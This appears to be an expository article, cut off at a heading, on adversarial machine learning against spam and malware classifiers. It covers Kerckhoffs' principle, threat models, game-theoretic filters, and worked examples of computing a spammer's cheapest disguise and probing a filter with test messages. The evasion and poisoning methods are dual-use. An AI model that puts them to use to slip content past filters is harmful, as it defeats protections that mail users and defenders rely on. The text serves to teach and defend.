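# Adversarial classification and the security principle of anticipating the attacker

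## Four security rules and the classifier that has an opponent

Adversarial classification means sorting items into harmful and harmless when someone alters the items so that they will be sorted wrongly. In spam filtering, for example, a spammer whose advertisements stop arriving will respell the product's name, pad the text with innocent words, or try something else until they arrive again. Antivirus scanners, fraud detectors and network intrusion detectors face similar opponents, as do, more recently, the filters that AI companies place around chatbots to catch requests for dangerous help. The person or program trying to defeat the classifier is called the attacker.

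The study of this problem is called adversarial machine learning. Newcomers often date it from 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool the neural networks that recognise objects. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work on spam ten years earlier. Computer security, which is older still, contributed the principle that designers should work out what an attacker will do before they release a system, and should assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Machine learning developed without this principle because of how classifiers learn.

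### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a rule that gives each item a label. In security work there are usually two labels, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, and so two ways to go wrong. A false negative is a harmful item let through; a false positive is a harmless item blocked. Nobody writes the rule by hand. A developer collects examples that already carry the right label, and a learning algorithm searches a large family of possible rules for the one that fits the examples best. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the usual form of the search. The algorithm picks the rule f that makes this quantity smallest:

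sum over all examples (x, y) of ℓ(y, f(x)), plus λ · ρ(f)

Here x is an item, y is its true label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated the rule is, and the weight λ sets how heavily to penalise that complexity. Without this second term, the algorithm could memorise the examples, including their quirks.

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied at length. It splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and scores each token by how often it has appeared in spam and in good mail. To classify a new message, SpamBayes combines the scores of its tokens as if each were independent evidence, then compares the combined score with two thresholds and files the message as spam, good or unsure. If "Rolex" has appeared almost only in spam, it makes a message more likely to be filed as spam,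 while a colleague's surname makes that less likely.

Developers usually expect a rule that fits last month's mail to fit next month's because they assume stationarity, meaning that the training examples and the items that arrive later come from the same probability distribution. They cannot count mistakes on messages that nobody has sent yet, but under stationarity they can estimate them from mistakes on old messages. Without it, a low error rate on the test data describes only past messages.

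### Data that change because of the classifier

Real data change over time, which is called concept drift in machine learning. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the usual division into two kinds. In one, the mix of items, P(X), changes while the right label for any given item stays the same, as when a firm starts writing to customers in Spanish. In the other, the link between item and label, P(y|X), changes, as when a newsletter people once wanted becomes junk. Either kind may happen all at once, through a period in which old and new overlap, in small steps, or in cycles.

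These categories describe how the data changed but not why. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) argues more generally that most definitions count any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) as drift, and so do not show which part of the process behind the data has changed. This omission is serious for a spam filter. When a spammer writes "V1@gra" for "Viagra", the change looks like the mildest kind of drift, because the string is new but its meaning is the same. The spammer made the change because the filter had learned the old string.

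Barreno and colleagues model attacks as a game. The defender picks a learning procedure H, and the attacker picks a procedure A for producing items. The defender's procedure turns training data X into a classifier, f = H(X). Later items then come from a distribution A(X, f), and each side adds up its gains and losses from the classifier's mistakes. Unlike in ordinary drift, the later items depend on f. People would take up new slang even if nobody filtered their mail, but they would not write "V1@gra". Attackers vary in how much they know about X and f. Some know nearly everything, while others can only send a message and see whether it arrives.

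When the data depend on the classifier f, they change in ways that exploit its weaknesses. Ordinary drift may or may not affect those weaknesses, but an attacker looks for them and sends as much as possible through any he finds. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, helps less than one would expect, because a retrained filter is a new f and spammers adapt to it again. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) call violations of stationarity the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms.

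Researchers who study drift sometimes leave attackers out to keep the problem manageable, but attackers are hard to exclude completely. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), which concerns the detection of network intrusions, excludes adversarial drift from its assumptions, yet its list of risks includes an intruder who shapes malicious traffic to resemble a harmless change in network behavior. A detector that has learned to tolerate natural change may miss such traffic.

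### Four guidelines from computer security

Anthony Joseph, Blaine Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein and J. D. Tygar worked together on secure learning at Berkeley. They built their textbook on the subject around four guidelines that security engineers already followed: proactive analysis, Kerckhoffs' principle, conservative design and threat modelling.

Proactive analysis means studying possible attacks before a system goes into wide use. Designers who find a flaw at that stage can still change the design. After that, they have to patch, rewrite or recall something people already depend on, and they lose some of those people's trust. Huang and colleagues compare security to chess, where a player needs a good plan but must also foresee the opponent's reply.

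The alternative to anticipating the attacker is a reactive arms race, as happened with spam. Filters had learned to read text, so in 2005 spammers put the text inside images. By 2006 and 2007 image spam was arriving in bulk, and defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts words from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs, and defenders turned to classifiers that analysed the images' visual texture. These defences were reactive, meaning that designers updated the classifier only after observing an attack. In proactive defence, designers identify likely attacks before release, simulate them, add countermeasures where they seem worthwhile, and repeat the process. Biggio and Roli recommend this approach because reactive defence cannot stop an attack nobody has seen before, although designers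 can simulate only the attacks they think of.

Kerckhoffs' principle is by far the oldest of the four. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers, at a time when armies had begun to send their orders by telegraph. Petitcolas (2023) gives the rules in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Under the second rule, the system must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Under the third, correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it easily. An army can replace a key in minutes, but it cannot replace a method that every signals clerk has learned, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a clerk. Petitcolas concludes that every secret is a possible point of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Designers don't have to publish a system, but they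 must design it as if the enemy had it.

In 1949 Claude Shannon made the same idea a formal assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*: "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and replied that a codebreaker who is unsure which of three ciphers is in use can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key, so the assumption is weaker than it looks. He added that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect an enemy to discover the system eventually. Shannon noted that game theory similarly assumes that an opponent finds out one's strategy. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applied the rule to computers in general under the name "open design".

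Kerckhoffs's principle is awkward to apply to a classifier, which has no exact equivalent of a cipher's key. Huang and colleagues say designers should assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm; anybody could download the source code of SpamBayes, for example. The features, meaning the properties of an item that the algorithm uses, might stay private, but many are standard for their task and an attacker can approximate the rest with simpler ones. A secret random ingredient would be closest to a real key, though the researchers knew of no strong guarantee that one helps. Organisations often protect their training data for other reasons, but the data are only partly secret, because a spammer knows roughly which words occur in English email and can contribute to the data by sending some. Barreno and colleagues add that, unlike a cipher's key, training data must resemble what the classifier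 will meet in the world, and the closer the resemblance, the easier the data are to guess.

So for classifiers, the principle is not to rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. It does not specify how much secrecy is realistic, a question that Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar admit they find difficult.

Conservative design extends the caution from what the attacker knows to everything else about the attacker. Designers should not assume limits on skill, patience or resources without a reason. Shannon's word "pessimistic" already implies the argument for this. A designer who overestimates the attacker wastes some effort, but one who underestimates the attacker can unexpectedly lose the whole system. Where they are unsure, Barreno and colleagues follow the common practice in security research and assume too strong an attacker rather than too weak a one.

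Taken to an extreme, though, the rule becomes self-defeating. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the classifier exactly and compute the best attack on it. An attacker who controls every training example leaves the learner almost nothing useful to learn. Almost any system does badly against such attackers. The textbook warns that assuming too little about the attacker invites surprise, but that assuming an all-powerful one reveals little about real attackers. Changes that harden a classifier against the worst case also generally make it somewhat less accurate in ordinary use.

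They address this by analysing several attackers of different strength to see how much each additional piece of knowledge or power helps. Against SpamBayes, for instance, the Berkeley researchers imagined an attacker who knew only what language the victim wrote in, another who knew which words were common in the victim's mail, and a third who could guess part of one particular message. Someone still has to judge which attacker is likely, but other people can see that judgement and argue with it.

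A threat model is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The analyst begins with what the system must protect and how to measure failure, then describes who might attack it, what they stand to gain, and what they can and cannot do. From this, the analyst estimates how much effort a given amount of damage would take. Saltzer and Schroeder's "work factor" was a forerunner of that last step. It compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker, although they thought it fitted computers less well than locks and safes. Dorothy and Peter Denning, writing on data security in 1979, held that no mechanism is perfectly secure and that a good one reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

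A threat model's usefulness depends on its details. The sender of an email controls every word of it but not its route, its time of arrival, or the information that mail servers add on the way. People who run SpamBayes on their own mail have no reason to mislabel it deliberately. An outsider will find it hard to trick them into marking spam as good, but easier to trick them into marking an odd, scrambled message as spam. The Berkeley researchers therefore concluded that the realistic danger in retraining SpamBayes was a filter that blocks good mail, and they concentrated on that. The conclusion fails when a large webmail service runs the same software, because the labels then come from account holders, some of whom may be spammers who mislabel messages on purpose.

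### Kinds of attack

To compare threat models, the Berkeley group sorted attacks by the attacker's influence over training, the kind of harm done, and how specific the target is.

Influence separates attackers who can affect what a classifier learns from those who can only interact with the finished classifier. Barreno and colleagues call these attacks causative and exploratory, respectively, but most researchers now use the better terms poisoning and evasion. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data, while an evasion attack alters an item so that the finished classifier mislabels it.

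The respelled drug name is an example of evasion. To illustrate poisoning, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words are present cannot tell the two apart, so once it has retrained on the harmless version as good mail, the sales pitch is more likely to get through. The filter must retrain before the campaign starts, and the trick works badly for words such as "Viagra" that are already strong evidence of spam.

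Both kinds of attack also affect the tools that run alongside a classifier. Because malware changes quickly, defenders pair their classifiers with drift detectors, programs that flag when new files no longer resemble the training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tried evasion and poisoning on the two together. Attacks designed for malware classifiers worked differently against the drift detectors, so testing the classifier alone does not show how the pair will behave.

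Attacks on a classifier can do three kinds of harm. An attack on integrity gets something harmful past the filter, such as spam that reaches the inbox (a false negative). An attack on availability makes the system useless to its owner, usually by causing false positives. For example, a spammer can mix ordinary business words into obvious spam, so that a filter trained on it starts to block ordinary business mail. The recipient may then switch the filter off, which lets the spam through. A dishonest trader may also use this attack to block a competitor's incoming orders. Huang and colleagues added attacks on privacy, in which the attacker uses the classifier's answers to infer something confidential about its training data. Someone who can send many test messages to a filter trained on one company's mail might work out which unusual names or project titles occur there.

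An attack's specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A spammer who wants to deliver one particular advertisement, or a trader who wants one particular bid to disappear, is making a targeted attack. A spammer who has fifty versions of an advertisement and needs only one to arrive is making an indiscriminate attack, which is easier because the filter has to stop all fifty.

The three properties vary independently, which gives eight kinds of attack in the original scheme and twelve once privacy is included. In the game described above, influence determines the attacker's available moves, since a poisoner acts before training as well as after it. Harm and specificity determine which mistakes benefit the attacker.

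In practice, some kinds of attack are much more common than others. According to Huang and colleagues, the known attacks by spammers on working filters were mostly evasion aimed at integrity, in which spammers disguised words that looked like spam or added words that did not. Attacks on availability that leave training alone are rare against the learning part of a system, and Barreno and colleagues suspect that anyone who merely wants to disrupt a service has simpler ways to do it. Evasion also hurts the spammer, because a message full of misspellings and stray vocabulary sells less. Dalvi and colleagues had already used this fact in 2004, in a game where the filter anticipates the evasion that hurts the spammer least.

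## A spam filter that computes the spammer's best reply

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter, and calculated the best move for each. Filters at the time usually used naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and engineers rebuilt them by hand after each new trick. The researchers wanted to calculate the spammer's next trick from the filter's own scores and correct for it in advance.

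### What each side gains and loses

Each side has a set of utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. The filter's owner gains from catching spam and delivering good mail, and loses from either kind of mistake. The spammer gains when spam gets through and does not care what happens to good mail. The spammer also pays for every feature of the message (here, every word) that has to change. Adding up the price of each single change gives W(x, x'), the cost of turning message x into message x'. The expected utilities are then:

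filter: sum over all (x, y) of P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features]

spammer: sum over all (x, y) of P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here x is the original message and y is its true label, + for spam and − for good mail. A(x) is the message after the spammer has altered it, and C(A(x)) is the label the filter gives the altered version. A leaves good mail unchanged. The cost of measuring features matters in fields such as counter-terrorism, where collecting another fact can take staff and equipment, but reading the words of an email costs almost nothing.

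Because the term W counts the cost of disguising a message, the spammer looks for the cheapest disguise that gets past the filter, and gives up if even that one costs more than delivery is worth.

Naive Bayes gives the spammer a clear target. Like SpamBayes, it scores each word and treats the words as independent evidence. A word's score is its log-odds, the logarithm of P(word | spam) / P(word | good), so words that are commoner in spam score above zero. The scores of all the words, plus a term for how common spam is overall, add up to the log-odds that the message is spam. The filter blocks the message when this total exceeds a threshold, which depends only on the owner's utilities:

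threshold = log [ (U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)) / (U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)) ]

The first sign in each pair of brackets is the filter's verdict and the second is the truth. If a correct verdict scores 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked good message −10, the filter blocks a message only when the odds that it is spam are higher than 11 to 2. If a blocked good message scores −1,000, the odds must be higher than about 500 to 1.

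### The cheapest disguise

One example is a filter that scores only four words. Absent words score 0, the term for the frequency of spam is 0, and the threshold is 1.0.

| Word | Score if present | Spammer's change | Score removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| viagra | +3.0 | disguise it | 3.0 | 4 |
| free | +1.5 | disguise it | 1.5 | 1 |
| meeting | −2.0 | add it | 2.0 | 1 |
| thesis | −1.0 | add it | 1.0 | 1 |

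An advertisement that contains "viagra" and "free" scores 4.5, so the spammer must lower the score by at least 3.5. Disguising "viagra" lowers it by only 3.0 and has a high cost because customers still have to recognise the product. Disguising "free" and adding "meeting" lowers it by exactly 3.5 at a cost of 2. The score is then 1.0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the message gets through. Every other combination that lowers the score enough costs at least 3. The spammer's best reply leaves the most incriminating word unchanged, which a designer who worried mainly about misspellings of "viagra" would not have expected.

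Dalvi and colleagues wrote the general problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible change gets a variable δ, equal to 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise:

minimise the sum of (cost · δ), subject to the sum of (score removed · δ) ≥ gap

The spammer needs the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap between the message's score and the filter's threshold, with at most one change per feature. If fractions of a change were possible, the spammer could simply make the changes that remove the most score per unit of cost, in order, until the gap closed. But a spammer can't add half a word, and with whole changes this method can overshoot the threshold and cost more than necessary. The problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It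 is therefore NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every such problem exactly in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

The difficulty depends on how finely the scores vary, so the researchers rounded them to a grid and used dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. On a grid of half-points, the gap in the example is 7 units, and the four changes remove 6, 3, 4 and 2 units. The algorithm finds the lowest-cost way to remove 7 units with the first change only, then with the first two, and so on. Disguising "viagra" alone is not enough. Disguising "free" as well closes the gap at a total cost of 5. If the spammer can also add "meeting", only 3 more units need to be removed. The algorithm looks up the lowest-cost way to do that (disguise "free", cost 1), which gives a total of 2. Allowing "thesis" does not improve on this.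 The running time grows with the gap, measured in grid units, times the number of possible changes, and a finer grid brings the answer as close to the exact one as the user likes.

The spammer then compares the cost of 2 with the value of getting a message delivered. If delivery is worth 20, as it was in the experiments, the disguise is worthwhile. The researchers also gave a quick test for messages that are not worth disguising. The most efficient change in the table lowers the score by 2.0 per unit of cost, so 20 units of cost can lower it by at most 40. A spammer whose message scores more than 40 above the threshold may as well send it unaltered.

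### The filter's answer

The filter sees only the disguised message. Most of what it learned from old mail still holds, including the share of spam and the wording of good mail. The spammer has changed one quantity, the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x'. To correct it, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that would end up as x':

P_A(x' | +) = sum of P(x | +) over every x for which A(x) = x'

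In the example, x' contains "viagra" and "meeting". As above, a spammer would send it in place of "viagra, free". A spammer whose message contained only "viagra" would add "meeting", and one whose message contained "viagra", "free" and "meeting" would disguise "free". Spam that already contained just "viagra" and "meeting" needs no change. Suppose that, among spam naming Viagra, one message in 10 contains "free", one in 100 independently contains "meeting", and none contains "thesis". Of every 1,000 such messages, 9 match x' before the spammers make any changes, and all 1,000 match it afterwards. This makes x' about 111 times as likely in spam as in the old data. The natural logarithm of 111 is 4.7, so the message's score rises from 1.0 to 5.7 and the filter blocks it.

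Checking every possible original would take far too long, but Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a disguise consists of several changes, a message that needed only some of those changes would end up in the same form. The filter can therefore look for originals that differ from x' in a single word and add up their probabilities to get a lower bound on the total. In the example, this finds 901 of the 1,000 messages, including the 9 that needed no disguise, which is more than enough for a correct verdict. The lower bound worked well in the researchers' experiments.

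The correction also lowers some scores. Every spammer in the model would have altered "viagra, free", so the corrected probability of receiving it as spam is zero, and the filter lets it through. This helps legitimate mail that resembles unaltered spam. But if a spammer doesn't behave as the model predicts and sends the advertisement unaltered, it will reach the inbox.

### The experiments

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. A second collection, Email-Data, held 642 good messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. The simulated spammer earned 20 for each delivery and had one of three ways to alter a message. Under "add words", each added word cost 1, so the spammer could afford up to 20. Under "add length", each added character cost 0.1, which allowed 200 characters.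 Under "synonym", the spammer could replace a word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each. These are the results on Ling-Spam when blocking a good message cost the filter 10:

| Attack | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes (of 481) | Spam missed by the filter of Dalvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add length | 477 | 94 |
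| Synonym | 408 | 164 |

A spammer who could only add text defeated ordinary naive Bayes almost completely. Under the same attack, the new filter missed about as many spam messages as naive Bayes had missed before it. The new filter was less able to counter synonym substitution. It blocked only one good message, in the synonym test, while naive Bayes blocked two. Raising the penalty for blocking good mail to 1,000 made both filters more lenient, and the new one then missed 164 spam messages under "add words" and 229 under "synonym". On Email-Data, where most of the mail was spam, the attacks made naive Bayes's average utility negative.

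The filter took under 5 milliseconds per email. Filters trained on Ling-Spam did only slightly worse on Email-Data than filters trained on Email-Data itself. But the simulated spammer had exactly the strategy and costs that the filter's designers had assumed, so the experiments measure how well the filter does when those assumptions are right.

Later work suggests that classifiers other than naive Bayes share this weakness. In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020) tested four standard classifiers on 4,601 emails, letting an attacker change at most two words per spam message. The accuracy of naive Bayes fell from 89% to 77%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest accuracy on unaltered mail, at 95%, and the lowest under attack, at 66%.

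### What the filter's designers had to assume

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side moves once and knows all the other's parameters. The spammer knows the filter's word scores and threshold, and the filter's designers know the spammer's costs and the value of a delivery. The paper also assumes that the spammer believes the filter is ordinary naive Bayes, uses the best disguise, and has not tampered with the training data. Finally, it assumes that changing a word in one step never costs the spammer more than changing it in two.

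The assumption that the spammer knows every word score is conservative and agrees with Kerckhoffs' principle, although Lowd and Meek objected in 2005 that real attackers lack such perfect knowledge. The assumption that the designers know the spammer's costs is optimistic, though the researchers thought that each side could usually make a rough guess. The assumption that the spammer takes the filter for naive Bayes breaks Kerckhoffs' principle, because the filter's correction works as calculated only while the spammer does not know about it. A spammer who learned of the correction would compute a new disguise against the corrected filter.

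One remedy would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A filter from such a pair could be public, because a spammer who knew exactly how it worked would have no better move than the one already in use. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in a special case, where each possible disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. They did not compute one for the general game. The calculation needs the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side has, and the number of strategies is enormous. Five words that may be present or absent make 32 possible messages, which a filter can sort into spam and good in over four billion ways. The best general algorithms take time exponential in the number of strategies, which makes the total triply exponential in the number of words. An equilibrium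 also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, and the theory does not show how to respond to one who doesn't.

They did simulate a longer game, in which the spammer built a new naive Bayes model from the filter's verdicts in each round and attacked that. The new filter beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but neither side's strategy stabilized. Spammers filled their messages with the words that looked most innocent, the next model learned to associate those words with spam, the spammers dropped them, and the words became innocent again. The filter's average utility alternated between two values.

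### Letting one side move first

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, criticised the 2004 model because its spammer responds only to the old filter, never to the new one. They used a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move and replies. The attacker moves first by transforming the bad items, and the defender then retrains the classifier as well as possible on the result. The attacker foresees this retraining and chooses the transformation that will leave the most profit after it.

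In one of their examples, a single telltale sign, such as a blacklisted address, appears in 80% of spam and 10% of good mail. Spam makes up 80% of all mail, and blocking a good message is three times as bad as missing a spam message. Before the attack, a filter that blocks every message with the sign stops 80% of spam. The spammer does best by removing the sign from 19/32 of the spam that carries it, about 59%. Beyond that point, so much spam would lack the sign that the filter's best reply would be to block all mail, and no spam would get through. At equilibrium the sign catches only about a third of spam. If blocking good mail is six times as bad as missing spam, the spammer removes the sign from 13/16 of the spam that carries it, and the filter's best reply is to let everything through.

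A designer can run this kind of calculation before paying for a feature. Some features that separate the classes very well in old data are worth little in the long run because attackers can easily alter them. The designer can also make features harder to fake. For online lending, the researchers suggested checking applicants' claims to own a home, which makes it harder to lie about, and then running the model again to see whether the check would be worth its cost.

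Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assumed that each player knows the other's utility function, that the defender sees the attacker's transformation before replying, and that the defender keeps to one type of classifier. Estimating the attacker's costs also requires examples from before attackers adapted, and the researchers suggested using spam from the mid-1990s.

Other researchers reverse the order of moves. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) has the filter move first, because in practice it is already running when a spammer starts to rewrite a message. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer built such a game in 2011, after a simultaneous one in 2009. They also argued against the simplest kind of game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in the min-max training used for image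 classifiers. A fraudster wants money from stolen account details, which is different from wanting the filter to make mistakes.

Whichever side moves first must anticipate the other's response. An attacker who moves first must foresee the retrained filter. If the filter comes first, its designers must foresee the attack, and they need a rule for which one to expect when several suit the attacker equally well. Brückner and Scheffer had formulated their model so that the attacker always had a single best reply. Benfield and colleagues allowed several and assumed the attacker would choose the one that hurts the filter most. Dropping that restriction gave more accurate predictions on later spam and fake reviews, although the designers still have to specify the attacker's objective.

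### Randomised thresholds

In 2017, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* computed all the Nash equilibria of a game with simpler payoffs than the 2004 game. The attacker chooses a behaviour v, earns a reward R(v), and loses a fixed amount c_d if the classifier detects the attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for each false alarm about normal users, whose behaviour follows a known distribution.

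In most cases no fixed classifier can be part of an equilibrium, because the attacker would change behaviour just enough to avoid being flagged and the defender would then want a different classifier. The defender therefore has to choose among classifiers at random. The researchers proved that the defender can do equally well by choosing only among classifiers that flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker meets a given threshold. With 10 possible behaviours there are 1,024 possible classifiers but only 11 of this kind, which makes the calculation feasible.

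The probabilities are set so that neither side can do better by changing them. Among the behaviours an attacker uses, a more profitable one must carry enough extra risk of detection to cancel its extra profit. If the attacker loses 50 when detected, a behaviour that earns 10 more than another must have a detection probability 0.2 higher. The attacker imitates normal users, choosing among the profitable behaviours mostly in proportion to how often normal users show them, so the defender gains nothing by flagging any one of them more often.

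This classifier's random choice of threshold plays nearly the same role as a cipher's key. The defender needs to hide only which threshold is in use, even if the attacker knows all the thresholds and their probabilities.

The model still requires both sides to know all the payoffs and to move once. It also gives the attacker the reward even after detection, which fits a malicious app that earns money until the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues pointed out that this reward assumption does not fit ordinary spam, because a blocked email earns nothing.

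Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much attackers gain from knowing whether a model is defended. The attackers they studied prepare a misleading picture on a stand-in model and then send it to the real one. The defender chooses whether to use a model with defences against such pictures, and the attacker chooses whether the stand-in should have them too. Over nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better on average when the stand-in and the target were both defended or both undefended. On one standard set of small pictures, undefended stand-ins reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 percentage points more than the best defended stand-ins did. Against defended targets, defended stand-ins had an advantage of about 5 points. In a game model of these choices, defenders sometimes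 did better by not revealing whether they had defences. A designer who follows Kerckhoffs' principle can keep this secret as long as the system's security doesn't depend on it.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's aims

All these games assume common knowledge, meaning that both sides share the same information about payoffs and probabilities. Rios Insua and colleagues called this assumption untenable in security, where each side tries to hide that information. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues replaced it with adversarial risk analysis, which analyzes the problem only from the defender's side and treats the attacker's move as an uncertain event.

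The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each unknown about the spammer: the value of a delivery, the loss from a blocked message, the cost of adding a word, risk tolerance, and the spammer's estimate of the chance that the filter will catch a given message. A computer draws one value from each distribution to create an imaginary spammer, then works out that spammer's best disguise. It repeats this many times, 1,000 in one set of experiments. When the filter receives a message x', it weights each possible original message x by the share of imaginary spammers who would turn x into x'. In the 2004 method, every weight was either 0 or 1.

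In the four-word example, the filter delivered the plain advertisement "viagra, free" because it assumed that no spammer would send it unaltered. If 5% of the imaginary spammers did so, the plain message would keep 5% of its original probability as spam. This would lower its score by 3.0, from 4.5 to 1.5, which is still above the threshold, so the filter would block it.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on three collections of mail against a spammer who could add up to two words. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 60% of the spam in one collection and all of it in the other two. The new filter missed 19%, 31% and 6%. It also blocked 4%, 13% and 4% of the good mail, and few people would accept a filter that blocked 13% of their good mail.

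A further test addressed the weakness of the 2004 experiments by giving the simulated spammer different beliefs about the risk of being caught from those the designers had assumed. When the difference was small, the game-theoretic filter and the new one performed about equally. As it grew, the game-theoretic filter got worse, while the new one's accuracy stayed above 87%. But if the designers allowed for too much uncertainty, the new filter did worse than the game-theoretic one against a spammer who behaved almost as expected.

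The analyst still has to guess at the distributions. The one for the spammer's estimate of the risk is especially hard to choose, because that estimate depends on what the spammer thinks of the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the designers think of spammers, and so on. The analyst has to stop somewhere, and Naveiro and colleagues stopped early by taking the filter's own estimate and adding some spread. They also assumed clean training data and a known list of possible changes. The length of that list affects speed, because n words allow 2^n possible manipulations, and the filter is usable only after the analyst rules most of them out or samples from them.

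*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to more kinds of classifier and to more than two labels. In one example, a classifier uses 76 yes-or-no features to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software. An unprotected classifier was right 69% of the time on unaltered programs and 42% when the attacker could disguise up to four features. To protect it, the analyst must estimate what the attacker gains by passing off each kind of malware as harmless, and which original programs the attacker could plausibly have altered to produce a disguised one.

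Adversarial risk analysis also assumes that the attacker maximises expected utility. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) drops this assumption in a Stackelberg game where the classifier moves first and people alter their features in response. It models their choices with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. A designer who uses such a model has to estimate the attacker's errors of judgement as well as their aims.

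## Finding a filter's weak points by sending it test messages

In the 2004 game the spammer knew every word score in the filter. Real spammers have to find out what a filter blocks, and one easy way is to open an account with the mail service, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) works out how many test messages, or queries, this takes.

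Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The attacker knows which features the filter uses, can send any message at all, and sees only the verdict. There is also an ideal message, xᵃ, which for a spammer is the advertisement that would sell best. Every departure from it has a cost:

a(x) = sum over all features i of aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The weight aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter c delivers:

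MAC(c, a) = the smallest a(x) among all x with c(x) = 0

Lowd and Meek call a family of filters learnable by reverse engineering if some procedure always finds a delivered message of minimal cost with polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the filter's description. With 100 features, a procedure that needs n² queries sends 10,000 messages, while one that needs 2ⁿ sends about 10³⁰, which is too many to be feasible. If the procedure only guarantees a cost within a factor k of the minimum, the family is k-learnable. The attacker needs to find only one low-cost message that the filter delivers, not the whole boundary between blocked and delivered messages.

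### A filter with two features

Suppose a filter measures the percentages of a message's text that are capital letters and links. It blocks the message when capitals + 4 · links exceeds 18, but the spammer doesn't know the 4 or the 18. The spammer's ideal advertisement has 9% capitals and 10% links, so it scores 49 and is blocked. An ordinary message with no capitals or links gets through. The spammer's penalty for changing the advertisement is 1 for each percentage point of capitals removed and 2 for each percentage point of links removed.

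1. **Find one feature that matters.** The spammer starts from the blocked advertisement and gives it the ordinary message's features, one at a time, until the verdict changes. Without capitals, the filter still blocks it. Removing the links as well produces the ordinary message, which the filter delivers, so links matter. This takes one query.
2. **Find the boundary along that feature.** With no capitals, the boundary lies somewhere between 0% and 10% links. The spammer tries 5% (blocked), 2.5% (delivered), 3.75% (delivered) and so on, halving the range each time. Seven queries place the boundary between 4.45% and 4.53%.
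3. **Measure the other feature against it.** The spammer goes back one point, to 3.45% links, and adds capitals until the filter blocks the message. It delivers 1%, 2% and 4% and blocks 8%, and four more queries narrow the range to between 4% and 4.25%. So after eight queries the spammer knows that about four points of capitals count as much as one point of links.
4. **Change the feature that gives the best return.** Removing a point of links costs twice as much as removing a point of capitals but lowers the score four times as much. The spammer therefore leaves the capitals alone and searches for the largest share of links that gets through. Seven queries give 2.19%.

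After sending 23 messages, the spammer has a disguise that costs 15.6, and the minimum is 15.5. Lowd and Meek's procedure has a shortcut for the third step. Given the costs, capitals could be the better choice only if two points of capitals outweighed one point of links, so a single test with 2% capitals would have replaced the eight tests.

Changing one feature is enough because the score and the cost are both sums over the features, and the spammer can change a feature by any amount. Each additional feature adds at most one more search, and each additional query in a search halves the remaining error. Lowd and Meek proved that for any linear filter with continuous features, the attacker can get as close to the minimal cost as desired with polynomially many queries.

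### Words that are present or absent

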